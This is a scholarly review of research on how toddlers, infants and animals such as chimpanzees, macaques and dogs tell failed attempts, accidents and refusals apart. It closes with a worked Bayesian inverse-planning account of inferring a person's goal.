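*Preschoolers’ behavioural reenactment of “failed attempts”* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2006) repeated the screen experiment with children averaging 31 and 41 months old. Other research had shown that children of about this age can understand intentions. The researchers predicted that if the test depends on this ability, seeing failed attempts should help children as much as seeing successes, and more than seeing only the start and end states. They tested ten children in each group at each age and scored only their first actions.

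| What the children saw | Target act first, 31 months | Target act first, 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 78% | 84% |
| Failed attempts | 65% | 52% |
| Start and end states only | 44% | 58% |
| Other handling | 20% | 18% |

With the two ages combined, children performed significantly more target acts after seeing successes than after seeing failed attempts. The failed-attempt and screened groups did not differ significantly, although among the younger children the failed-attempt group did 21 points better. Huang and colleagues take this as support for emulation because they had found the same pattern in infants.

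However, the same pattern could also weaken their original argument. If children who understand intentions also score about the same in the failed-attempt and screened groups, then similar scores in 19-month-olds are not evidence that infants lack that understanding. The test may be a poor measure of it at either age.

The older children also copied the failures themselves more often. They began by reproducing the miss on 34% of trials at 41 months, compared with 10% at 31 months, and copied the other handling on 54% of trials, compared with 22%. Huang and colleagues doubt that the older children thought the adult wanted them to miss. They suggest that seeing a loop move towards a prong prompts children to hang it up, and that three-year-olds are better at holding back this response and copying what they saw.

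Whatever the reason, dropping the loop does not show that a child has misunderstood the adult. Huang and colleagues conclude that intention-reading, emulation and copying movements all contribute, a more moderate position than a pure emulation account.

### How well the finding has held up

Huang and Charman described Meltzoff's result as well replicated by 2005, citing Bellagamba and Tomasello's experiment, the first London study, the puppet study by Johnson and colleagues, and a 2004 study by Sanefuji and colleagues of children aged 12 to 24 months. Different teams ran these studies separately, not as a coordinated replication.

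Toddlers probably learn something from failed attempts, but less than from successful ones. Meltzoff's finding that toddlers often complete acts they have only seen fail has held up better than his finding that they do so as often as after seeing successes. In Bellagamba and Tomasello's study, 18-month-olds performed 84% of target acts after a full demonstration and 72% after failed attempts. The gap was wider in the two London experiments, at 22 and 26 percentage points, and the advantage of successes was statistically significant for preschoolers' first actions.

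*Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019) reports a multi-laboratory replication of a study of where infants expect an action to lead. It found that infants anticipated paths rather than goals. The infants watched actions and did not re-enact them, so the result doesn't count directly against Meltzoff's, but it shows that an influential finding about infants and goals can fail when several laboratories repeat it.

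Studies that measure how long infants look at an event face a similar dispute. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, in *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, acknowledge that simpler processes may explain some of the results that researchers have attributed to an understanding of goals.

### A result that would separate the accounts

To tell intention-reading from emulation, an experimenter would have to keep the objects' movements the same and change only whether the person seems to be trying. Itakura's robot experiment comes close, because whether children completed the robot's failed acts depended on eye contact, which emulation alone would not predict. But making eye contact is not the same as trying, and those children were older than Meltzoff's.

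A cleaner test would show 18-month-olds a human adult failing to hang a loop on a prong. One group would see him watching the prong and apparently trying to reach it, and another would see him looking elsewhere as the loop slipped from his hand. In both groups the loop would follow the same path and fall in the same place beside the prong, and neither group would see it hanging there. A third group would see him succeed while looking elsewhere, to check that infants still learn from an inattentive adult. If infants hung up the loop equally often after both kinds of failure, and the groups were large enough to detect a modest difference, emulation would be the better explanation. If they hung it up mainly when he had seemed to be trying, and still learned from the inattentive success, the loop's movement could not explain the difference.

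## How toddlers tell accidents from intended acts

Experimenters can also test whether infants notice what an adult meant to do without having the adult fail. In Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, 20 infants each watched an adult complete two actions on the same toy. The adult said "There!" after an action she was supposed to have meant and "Woops!" after one she was supposed to have done by accident. After both actions, something interesting happened, and the infants then had a turn to make it happen themselves. They copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones.

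### Two actions before one result

The infants saw both actions before the result occurred, so an infant who simply copied the adult would have done both. The accident came first on some toys and second on others, so an infant who copied only the adult's last action would have copied accidents about as often as intended acts. On a third set of toys, the adult marked both actions as intended. This kept accidents from becoming too common and added another check, because an infant who distinguishes intended acts from accidents should copy both actions on these toys.

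*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a set of short tests for young children, includes a quick version in which the experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!". Children score a point if they press the button without flapping the lid. Because the intended act comes second, a child who copies only the last action also passes, so this version gives weaker evidence of whether children understand accidents.

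Emulation and stimulus enhancement may explain why toddlers complete failed acts, but they do not easily explain why toddlers prefer the intended action to the accidental one. The toy allows both actions, and the adult has drawn attention to both.

The test is also easier than Meltzoff's in one respect, because the infant doesn't have to produce an action that nobody has shown. For the same reason, it can't show whether infants know what the adult was trying to do when she slipped, since they only need to treat the slip as something not to copy.

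### How often infants copied the accident

In her Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Fourteen- to 18-Month-Olds Infer Intentions From Intonation*, Sakkalou (2007) repeated the experiment with 22 infants. Each wooden box had two movable parts on the front. On one box, the experimenter rolled one part and lifted the other, then secretly made a puppet dance in a window by working it from behind. Rolling was the intended action for some infants and the accident for others, so a preference for one movement could not produce the result.

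Infants copied the intended action on 68% of the turns on which they responded, and the accident on 48%. These figures include turns on which they did both. In a second experiment, described below, the experimenter used Greek words instead of English ones with 41 other infants. The table breaks down the turns in both experiments.

| What the infant did | "There!" and "Whoops!" | Greek words |
|---|---|---|
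| Intended action only | 52% | 52% |
| Accident only | 32% | 25% |
| Both, in the order shown | 9% | 12% |
| Both, in the reverse order | 7% | 10% |

On about half of their turns, infants copied one part of the adult's demonstration and left out the other. A learner that could only accept or reject a whole demonstration could not do this. But infants also copied the accidental action alone on a quarter to a third of their turns, so their preference for intended actions was far from a rule.

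Part of the preference could have come from the reward. On the infant's turn, the puppet appeared only if the infant did the intended action, and each toy came up twice, so an infant who happened to do the intended action the first time could have repeated it because it worked. Sakkalou therefore looked separately at the first turn of the Greek-word experiment, before the infants could learn which action worked. Among the older infants (from about 16 months), 63% did only the intended action and 15% did only the accidental one. Among the younger infants, 24% did only the intended action and 41% did only the accidental one, though this difference was not statistically significant. So the older infants' preference did not depend on the reward.

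### Is "Whoops!" just a signal to skip something?

By 14 months, most infants have probably heard "whoops" many times, usually when someone has dropped or spilled something. They could have learned that an action followed by this word is not worth repeating, without understanding that the adult did it by accident.

This is why Sakkalou ran the experiment with two Greek words, "Nato" and "Ochi", which were unfamiliar to the infants. For about half of the infants, the experimenter said "Nato" in a tone that suggested she had meant to do the action and "Ochi" in a tone that suggested she had slipped. For the rest, she swapped the words. The intended tone was louder and longer and fell in pitch, while the accidental tone rose.

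These infants copied the intended action on 75% of their turns and the accident on 48%. The preference was no weaker than with English words, so infants don't need to recognise "whoops" to favour intended actions over accidents.

The experimenter might also have given the accidents away with her face or hands. To check, Sakkalou had someone watch a few of the recordings with the sound off and judge which actions were accidents. This person was right 58% of the time for the English-word experiment and 48% for the Greek one, where guessing would give 50%. The voice was therefore probably the main cue, though an infant might notice things that one adult misses.

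However, infants could have learned to skip actions that come with a certain tone of voice, just as they could with a certain word. The experimenter sounded satisfied after the intended actions, and surprised and dissatisfied after the accidents. An infant could copy whatever seemed to please her, or could take the satisfied tone to mean that the action had worked and repeat it to get the puppet. Neither explanation requires the infant to think about what the experimenter intended.

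Sakkalou suggested testing whether infants rely on how positive or negative a tone sounds by comparing tones that are equally positive or negative. In *Babies can tell whether you made a mistake or not*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2012) notes that the tones used for accidental and intended acts do not correspond simply to disapproval and approval. Infants are therefore less likely to be following a rule such as "copy what sounds approving", but they might still have learned a rule about more complicated sound patterns.

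Infants also seem to notice the difference when they don't have to imitate anyone. In another of Sakkalou's experiments, infants looked longer at scenes in which the accidental tone went with the result. Perhaps they did not expect a slip to make the toy work, although the unusual combination of sound and event could also have held their attention. In *Distinguishing intentional from accidental actions in orangutans* (1998), an experimenter marked one box on purpose and another by accident. Three-year-old children and two species of ape tended to choose the box marked on purpose, especially in the early trials, so they are unlikely to have learned the preference during the test.

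### A weaker preference before 16 months

The 20 infants in the original experiment spanned four months in age. Toddlers change quickly over that time, so the older ones may account for much of the result. In Sakkalou's Greek-word experiment, infants older than about 16 months did only the intended action on 57% of their turns and only the accidental one on 20%. For younger infants, the figures were 47% and 30%, and the difference was not significant. The experiment included only 19 younger infants, so it could have missed a modest preference, and the difference between the two age groups also fell just short of significance.

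Sakkalou and her supervisor, Merideth Gattis, published larger versions of both experiments in 2012, with 28 infants hearing the English words and 56 the Greek. According to Jarrett, it was again the infants older than 16 months who favoured the intended actions when tone was their only cue.

The best evidence about younger infants comes from *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation* (Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues, 2013), in which 37 infants aged 14 months took the Greek-word test. Over eight turns, they copied an average of 5.41 intended actions and 5.05 accidents, so as a group they hardly distinguished between the two.

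Some of them did, though, and the researchers could compare these infants with the rest because all 37 had taken a different test a month earlier. In that test, an experimenter made a toy animal hop to the far end of a board. If there was a little house or tower at the end, infants tended to copy where the animal went. If the board was empty, they tended to copy the hopping, as if that were the goal. The experimenter made the same kind of noises in both cases, so infants could not use her tone of voice to decide what to copy.

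Infants who copied the apparent goal in the animal game were more likely to favour the intended actions a month later. The correlation was 0.46, so one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. Among the 21 infants who had mostly copied the goal with the animals, 59% of the actions they copied at 14 months were intended, compared with 43% for the other 16. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that infants are just responding to the surprised tone, because an infant who had only learned to skip actions followed by that tone would have no obvious reason to do better with the animals.

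The comparison has a weakness, because ten of the 16 infants in the lower group copied nothing in the animal game. Their low scores may reflect shyness or boredom more than a failure to see the goal. Sakkalou and colleagues found no link between infants' scores and how much they watched the demonstrations, but an infant can watch closely and still not want to join in.

Olineck and Poulin-Dubois (2005) also found that infants aged 14 to 18 months copied intended actions more than accidents, though those under 16 months were less likely to do so. They gave 14-month-olds Meltzoff's failed-attempt test too, and found no relation between scores on the two tests. They suggested that the tests might draw on different skills, since the adult signals her intentions in only one of them. Sakkalou and colleagues doubt this, because their own two tests differed in the same way and the scores were still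 related. They think it more likely that infants complete failed acts by learning about outcomes, as Huang and colleagues argue.

The 14-month-olds may simply have been too young for a relation to show. Johnson, Booth and O'Hearn found that 15-month-olds complete failed acts, but Bellagamba and Tomasello found that 12-month-olds seldom do, so the ability may only be emerging at 14 months. If most 14-month-olds score poorly on Meltzoff's test, their scores will vary too little to correlate strongly with other measures.

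### When the adult had no choice

An adult can do something on purpose that is still not worth copying. For example, a man with broken arms might push a lever with his foot. Psychologists call it rational imitation when children copy an odd method more often if the adult chose it freely than if circumstances forced it. In the best-known experiment, by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, 69% of those who had seen her with her hands free used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her using her hands to hold a blanket around herself.

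Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, tested younger infants with a toy dog and a cardboard house. The experimenter walked the dog up to the door, then made it jump in through the chimney. The door was locked for half of the 32 infants and wide open for the others, but it was always open when the infants had their turn. Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the open door used the chimney at least once in two trials, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen the locked one.

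The difference came mainly from the second trial and was not significant in the first. Schwier and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the direction they predicted. A two-sided exact test on the overall counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. *Beyond Rational Imitation* lists this experiment among several that found the effect at 12 or 14 months.

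In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) tested a possible alternative explanation for the lamp experiment: an adult wrapped in a blanket up to the neck looks so odd that infants pay less attention to what she does with her head. They first reproduced the original effect. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the experimenter's hands were free, and four of 14 did when she was holding the blanket. For another group, she was already wrapped in the blanket during a five-minute warm-up, in which she kicked a ball to the infant instead of using her hands. These infants had more time to notice that her hands were occupied, yet 11 of 15 copied the head touch.

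Beisert and colleagues conclude that distraction, rather than reasoning about the adult's options, explains the effect. Their result is hard to reconcile with rational imitation, though an infant who has just played for five minutes with someone who won't use her hands might think that avoiding using hands is part of the game.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the effect. They tested 30 children in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. Half of the laboratory group and 42% of the other group copied the head touch after a delay, with no significant difference in either group between children who had seen the experimenter's hands and those who had seen them covered. Unlike in the original study, the experimenter did not pretend to be cold, so the children had less reason to think that she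 needed her hands for the blanket. In the laboratory, only ten children saw her hands uncovered, too few to rule out a fairly large effect.

The experiment with the dog avoids the problem of the blanket, but the door may have distracted some infants. Those who had seen it locked found it open when their turn came, while for the others the door had not changed. A door that has just opened may be more tempting to put a dog through.

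## Unwilling or unable: how infants and other animals respond

Psychologists test whether a chimpanzee can tell a failed attempt from a refusal by comparing its behavior in two situations where it doesn't get a grape. In one, a person tries to hand over the grape but drops it just before the chimpanzee can take it. In the other, the person holds out the grape but snatches it back, intending to keep it.

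In the unwilling-unable test, an experimenter hands an observer food or toys several times, but on some turns she does not hand the item over. She may seem unwilling, for example by teasing the observer with it, or unable, because she clumsily drops it or a barrier blocks the way. She keeps her movements as similar as she can in the two cases, and the observer does not get the item in either.

Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, measure the observer's patience. They reason that a person who is willing but temporarily unable to give food is more likely to give some later, so an observer that recognises this should wait longer for her than for someone who is teasing. As in Meltzoff's experiments, the experimenter is acting, and on these turns she never plans to hand over the food, even when she seems to be trying.

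### Chimpanzees at a feeding hole

In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) tested 12 zoo chimpanzees without training them first. The experimenter passed pieces of fruit through a small opening in a clear plastic panel. On some trials he brought a piece close and pulled it away before the chimpanzee could take it. On others he dropped it or could not fit it through the hole. Call and colleagues report that the chimpanzees produced more behaviors, such as begging, and left earlier when he seemed unwilling than when he seemed unable.

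Neither measure separated teasing from both kinds of inability, however. According to Völter and colleagues, the chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when the experimenter teased them than when something blocked the food, but teasing and dropping did not differ significantly. They left sooner when he teased them than when he dropped the food, but teasing and blocking did not differ significantly. With only 12 animals, the experiment could easily have missed real differences.

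A chimpanzee that soon leaves a blocked hole may understand that the person wants to hand over the fruit but also see that he can't. How long it waits depends on how likely the food is to arrive, and the person's willingness is only part of that. The clumsy person therefore makes a better comparison, since his next try could succeed.

Call and Tomasello (2008) recall their earlier conclusion that chimpanzees predict what others will do from past experience, without understanding the others' goals. By 2005 they had changed their minds. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter, Call and colleagues, 2005) argues that great apes understand the basics of intentional action.

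### Infants from nine months

In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), a woman handed toys to infants of 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. Sometimes she teased the infant with a toy or played with it herself, and sometimes she tried to hand it over but accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling than when she was unable, reaching for the toy more and looking away from her more. Six-month-olds showed no difference.

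The infants could have reached for the toy simply because it kept coming close, but that would not explain why they also looked away more.

Behne and colleagues conclude that infants begin to understand goal-directed action at around nine months. Tomasello and colleagues think six-month-olds know what people usually do in familiar situations and see that people move by themselves. In their account, infants later understand that a person has a goal and keeps trying until the world matches it. An infant who understands this has a reason to wait for a woman who has just dropped a toy.

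The age at which infants can tell an unwilling adult from an unable one is less certain than the finding that they can. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, cite a 2010 experiment by Marsh and colleagues in which six-month-olds also distinguished between goals when the adult's movements were similar.

Infants pass this test well before they start completing failed acts, which Meltzoff dates to about 15 months. They may therefore recognise that someone is failing about half a year before they can complete the act themselves.

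### Monkeys, parrots, horses and dogs

Researchers have adapted the test for several other species. Phillips and colleagues tested capuchin monkeys in 2009, and Péron and colleagues tested African grey parrots in 2010. Canteloup and Meunier tested Tonkean macaques, and Trösch, Bertin and colleagues tested horses in *Unwilling or willing but unable* (2020). Several teams have tested dogs, including Schünemann, Keller and colleagues in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021) and Völter and colleagues in 2023.

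| Species and study | Sample | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys (Phillips and colleagues) | 6 | How soon they left | Left a teasing person sooner than a clumsy one | Very few animals, which also tended to leave early when a barrier blocked the food |
| Tonkean macaques (Canteloup and Meunier) | 15 | Grabbing, begging, looking elsewhere | Grabbed more and begged less when the person was unwilling | The feeding hole was shut only when the person was unable |
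| Grey parrots (Péron and colleagues) | 3 | Reactions to the person | Reacted differently to teasing and to a barrier | Three birds, and no clumsy person for comparison |
| Horses (Trösch and colleagues) | 21 | Looking away, staying near the person | Reacted differently to a teasing person and a clumsy one | Left sooner when a barrier blocked the food than when the person was clumsy, though she was willing both times |
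| Dogs (Schünemann and colleagues) | 51 | How soon they walked round a barrier to the person | Came sooner when the person was unable | The person made a different exclamation in each condition, and dropped food may have attracted the dogs |
| Dogs (Völter and colleagues) | 96, in two experiments | Time away from the person, looking away, sitting or lying down | Stayed near a clumsy person longer than a teasing one | Pet dogs may already have learned what usually follows each action |

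In all of these studies, the animals responded differently in at least one way to an unwilling person than to an unable one, but the difference did not always go in the same direction. Völter and colleagues predicted that dogs would look away more from an unwilling person, as infants do. Canteloup and Meunier predicted that macaques would look away more from an unable person, and found that they did. Looking away is a weak test of understanding if a difference in either direction can count as evidence for it.

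### The macaques and the open hole

In Canteloup and Meunier's study of macaques, an experimenter moved a raisin back and forth between herself and a feeding hole. In the unwilling condition, the hole was open but she kept the raisin just out of the monkey's reach. In the unable condition, she made the same movements but her hand struck a shutter over the hole. In a third condition, she moved a pebble instead and left the raisin on the table. Each macaque saw each condition six times.

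The macaques spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when the person was unwilling, 14% when she was unable, and 6% trying to grab the pebble. They begged an average of 1.6 times per trial when she was unwilling, 2.4 times when she was unable, and 4.4 times with the pebble. They stayed in their seat more than 95% of the time in every condition, so leaving early could not be used to measure impatience.

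Canteloup and Meunier argue that the monkeys can't have relied on the person's movements, because these were the same each time. But the shutter did differ, and a monkey that knew only that food can pass through an open hole and not a closed one would also grab more when the hole was open. Canteloup and Meunier acknowledge that macaques might learn such a rule without thinking about what the person wants.

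Canteloup and Meunier originally had another argument that the macaques weren't simply frustrated at not getting food. The macaques seemed to threaten the unwilling person more, but to yawn and scratch themselves, which are signs of frustration, more with the person who was unable. If they were only frustrated, both kinds of behaviour should have followed the same pattern. In a *Correction* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2019), they reanalysed the data after learning of errors in their statistics. Only four of the 15 macaques had made any threats, too few to analyse, and yawning and scratching no longer differed significantly between the two conditions. The differences in grabbing and begging remained.

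### Dogs waiting for sausage

Völter and colleagues' first experiment better separates willingness from physical access because it includes a clumsy person as well as a blocked hole. In Vienna, a woman sat behind a clear panel with holes and fed slices of sausage to each of 48 pet dogs. She withheld the sausage for 30 seconds on 12 turns, four in each of three conditions. In the teasing condition, she brought the sausage to the hole and quickly pulled it back. In the clumsy condition, she dropped it at the hole, and it rolled down a ramp towards her. When the hole was blocked, she pushed the sausage against a plastic cover. She wore a mask, kept a neutral expression and said nothing during these turns.

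The dogs spent the least time away from the woman when she was clumsy, more when she was teasing, and the most when the cover blocked the hole. How much they looked away followed the same order. Software that tracked their positions from eight cameras also showed that they roamed least when she was clumsy, so the result does not depend on how a person scored the videos.

When the cover was in place, the dogs also spent more time at the side of the enclosure, where only wire mesh separated them from the woman. They may have been looking for another way to get the sausage, or they may have gone where they could smell it better.

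Sitting or lying down was the only behavior that differed between teasing and both kinds of inability, and the dogs did it most when the woman teased them. Völter and colleagues had decided in advance to treat it as a sign that a dog no longer expected food. But owners often train dogs to sit for food, so a dog that sits may be asking for the sausage rather than giving up on it. Völter and colleagues also consider that the dog may be trying to appease the person.

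### Could the animals be following simple cues?

The psychologists Povinelli and Vonk have argued that an animal can link types of behaviour with what usually follows them, without representing anyone's intentions. The dogs had many chances to learn such links at home. Dogs often get to eat food that someone drops, while people tend to snatch away food that a dog is not allowed to eat. A dog with this experience would wait longer for the clumsy woman even if it did not know what she intended.

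Past experience is especially hard to rule out as an explanation in the experiment by Schünemann and colleagues, because their experimenter said "ha-ha!" when teasing, "oops!" when dropping the food and "oh!" when something blocked it. Dogs may know some of these sounds or respond to the tone, much as infants might learn to ignore actions that come with "Whoops!". Völter and colleagues removed the words for this reason.

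The dogs could also be using the direction of the movement as a cue. The sausage moves back with the hand when the person teases, but falls when she is clumsy. In a second experiment with 48 other dogs, Völter and colleagues had the teasing person move her hand back and down, closer to the path of the dropped sausage. The dogs still spent more time away from her than from the clumsy person. This makes it less likely that they were simply responding to direction, though they could still see whether the food was in the person's hand or rolling down a ramp.

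Call and colleagues also tested whether chimpanzees simply react to food they can see but cannot get. They added a condition in which the experimenter put the food on a platform and left. The chimpanzees begged and demanded less than when he stayed, and they left sooner. Their behaviour therefore depended on whether a person was there, but this doesn't show what they thought he wanted.

Capuchins reacted differently to an unwilling and an unable person, but not when Phillips and colleagues replaced the person with inanimate rods. This is evidence against the idea that the path of the food alone determines how they react. The rod experiment has the same weakness as Meltzoff's experiment with the pincers, because monkeys may expect little from rods whatever the rods do. Phillips and colleagues also suggest that capuchins may understand only that living things can move by themselves and objects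 cannot.

No version of the experiment can remove every visible difference between the conditions, since an observer can only learn about an intention from the person's actions or the surroundings. A barrier changes the surroundings even if the movements stay the same, while clumsiness changes the movements. Experimenters can make simple rules a less plausible explanation by having the person fail in many unrelated ways, because the animal would then need a separate rule for each. The chimpanzee results offer limited support here, because teasing differed from clumsiness on one measure and from blocking on another.

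Tests of whether animals distinguish accidents from intended acts also give mixed results. Apes preferred a box that a person had marked on purpose, but chimpanzees in a similar experiment showed no such preference, and Tonkean macaques showed no sign of recognising the person's goal in such a test. Canteloup and Meunier suggest that this task is harder because the monkey has to understand that the person is trying to tell it where the food is. In their own experiment, the monkey only had to judge whether food was coming.

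### Dogs did not go on to favour the clumsy person

If dogs recognise that one person is unwilling to feed them and another is clumsy, they might later prefer the clumsy one. Völter and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by having one woman act unwilling and another act clumsy. When both women later stood still in the room, 47% of the dogs that approached either of them went to the clumsy one first. When each woman pointed to a different bowl, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from chance.

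The two women had given each dog equal amounts of food on the turns in between, which may have cancelled out any preference. Some dogs might also have approached the teasing woman to appease her. But dogs seem slow to form such preferences even when one person is more generous. In *Do dogs form reputations of humans?*, 40 dogs had direct experience of a generous person and a selfish one. Three then chose one person significantly more often than the other, though one or two in 40 would do so by chance, and one of the three preferred the selfish person.

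Schünemann and colleagues suggest that an understanding of intentions can be partial. Dogs may recognise an intention in action, for example that someone lay down willingly rather than tripped, without attributing plans to anyone. Such a dog could wait while a woman fumbles with sausage without having an opinion of her a minute later.

Dogs also do poorly when they have to work out what caused a failure. Bastos, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Do dogs rationally infer the causes of failed actions?*, had dogs watch two people try to open two pet gates. In the first experiment, one person opened both gates and the other opened neither, which suggests the second person was incompetent. In the second experiment, both people opened the same gate and failed to open the other, which suggests the unopened gate was stuck. One person then stood at each gate while the dog's owner called from the far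 side. The 20 dogs in the first experiment did not favour the competent person, and the 20 in the second did not favour the working gate.

Bastos and colleagues based their experiment with dogs on one in which Gweon and Schulz showed infants two adults using a toy that sometimes failed to make a sound. If both adults had succeeded half the time, infants who then could not work the toy tended to reach for a different one. If one adult had always succeeded and the other had always failed, they tended to hand the toy to a parent. The infants apparently blamed the toy in the first case and themselves in the second. The dogs' task was harder in one respect, because they had to expect that a person who had opened a gate earlier would open it again for them. Each dog made only two choices.

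### Do chimpanzees finish failed acts?

An infant in Meltzoff's experiment has to work out that the loop belongs on the prong. A chimpanzee at the feeding hole wants the fruit and already knows what success would look like, because the same person has just handed it several pieces. It only has to judge why the fruit has not arrived, which an observer can do without being able to discover a goal it has never seen.

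There is little evidence that chimpanzees can take this further step. In a procedure similar in many ways to Meltzoff's, Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) gave chimpanzees and children a plastic tube that could be opened in two places. Some watched a member of their own species open the tube, some saw the opening actions while the tube stayed shut, and some saw only the opened tube. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results they had seen, whereas the children often reproduced the actions. An animal that learns mainly from results can learn little from a failed attempt.

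Researchers who think apes can understand the goal of a failed attempt cite a 2005 study by Tomasello and Carpenter. The study involved three young chimpanzees, which is too few to show how common the ability is.

A chimpanzee that does not finish an act may still have understood it. Canteloup and Meunier cite a 2013 experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues in which chimpanzees recognised successful actions but did not imitate them. Chimpanzees sometimes help people who are struggling to reach something, but a person trying to open a tube may not seem to need help. Tomasello and colleagues argue that apes understand goals but lack the human motivation to share them and take part in joint activities. If so, chimpanzees could do badly on Meltzoff's test because they do not want to join in.

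Völter and colleagues describe an experiment in which a dog did something close to completing an unfinished act. The dog had learned to copy people on command. When a person jumped as though over a hurdle, with no hurdle there, the dog jumped over a real one some distance away. It may have worked out what the person was miming, or it may have recognised a familiar exercise and gone to the equipment for it.

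## Computing a goal from a failed plan

Some cognitive scientists and roboticists treat working out which goal a person has as a probability calculation. They can then check which assumptions about human error produce the right goal from a failed attempt.

The calculation rests on Bayes' rule, which takes this form for goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior, P(goal), is the probability of the goal before the person acts. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the probability of these actions if the person has that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions. When the likelihood comes from a model of how people plan, researchers call the method inverse planning.

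### Three drops near a prong

Suppose an adult drops a loop three times, and the observer measures how far to the left or right of the prong it lands each time. It lands once 3 cm to the left (−3), once 3 cm to the right (+3) and once directly below the prong (0).

If the adult wants to hang the loop, the observer expects his drops to follow a bell curve centred on the prong with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so about two thirds should land within 3 cm of it. If he doesn't care where he drops the loop, every point along a 30 cm stretch of table is equally likely.

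If he wants to hang the loop, the bell curve has a height of 0.081 at −3 and +3 and 0.133 at 0, and multiplying the three heights gives about 0.00087. If he wants to drop it anywhere, the height is 1/30 each time, and the product is about 0.000037. The three drops are about 23 times as likely under the first goal as under the second. An observer who first gave hanging a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, should now put the odds at nearly 6 to 1 in its favour, a probability of about 0.85.

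This conclusion depends on how clumsy the observer takes the adult to be. If the observer assumed a standard deviation of 1 cm instead of 3, a 3 cm miss would be so rare that the same drops would be almost five times as likely under "drop it anywhere" as under "hang the loop". The probability that the adult meant to hang the loop would fall to about 0.05, so an observer who expects near-perfect aim would conclude that the adult was not aiming at the prong.

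The adult might also want to drop the loop beside the prong, on either side. For this goal, the observer expects the drops to follow an equal mixture of two bell curves, centred at −3 and +3 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The table shows how well each goal explains two sets of drops, compared with dropping the loop anywhere.

| Goal | Drops at −3, +3 and 0 | All three drops at +3 |
|---|---|---|
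| Hang the loop | 23 times as likely | 14 times as likely |
| Drop it beside the prong | 5 times as likely | 214 times as likely |
| Drop it anywhere | 1 | 1 |

The scattered drops are about five times as likely if the demonstrator meant to hang the loop as if they meant to drop it beside the prong, mainly because someone aiming for either side would rarely land in the middle. When all three drops land at +3, they are about 15 times as likely if the goal was to drop the loop beside the prong. If the prior is 0.2 for hanging and 0.4 for each of the other two goals, the posterior for hanging is 0.67 after the scattered drops and 0.03 after the identical ones.

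An observer can locate a goal from misses scattered around it, but repeated identical misses suggest that the demonstrator acted deliberately. On this analysis, toddlers may have inferred where Meltzoff's adult was aiming from his scattered misses. An experimenter could test this by having the adult miss in the same place every time.

The calculation assumes that each miss is independent, but some people err in the same direction every time. Suppose an adult who wants to hang the loop has a constant sideways bias, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and his drops vary by about 1 cm around it. Three drops at +3 cm are then almost exactly as likely as if he meant to drop the loop beside the prong. To tell these goals apart, the observer would need other evidence, such as where he looks or whether he keeps trying.

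### Judging where someone is going

Most goals take several actions to reach, so the observer needs to know how likely each action is under each goal. The usual answer is a noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best one. If each step carries a penalty of 1, a move that leads to a route one step shorter is e^β times as likely as the alternative, or about 1.6 times as likely at β = 0.5 and 7.4 times at β = 2.

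Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot, described as an alien, moving through a simple maze with three possible destinations, A, B and C. Each animation stopped before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each destination was to be its goal. In some of the 99 animations, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut.

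When the dot went around the wall even though the gap offered a quicker way to B, people judged B a less likely goal than when the wall was solid. The noisy-choice model predicts this, because a dot heading for B would probably have gone through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared a rule of thumb, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, with three versions of inverse planning. One assumed a single fixed goal, one allowed the goal to change, and one allowed a stop on the way. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier moment. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

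| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model because most paths pointed clearly to one destination. It failed when the latest moves fitted both destinations A and B but the earlier route around the wall made A more likely. People's judgments reflected the earlier route, as did the predictions of models that used the whole path.

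The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, and it fitted best at β = 0.5. The changing-goal model could explain it as a change of goal, and in the first experiment it fitted best at β = 2, which implies less noise. An observer who has more ways to explain odd behaviour therefore does not have to assume that people are so erratic. But none of these models allowed for a person who keeps one goal and plans badly, and every move in the mazes had its intended effect.

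### Slips, bad plans and false beliefs

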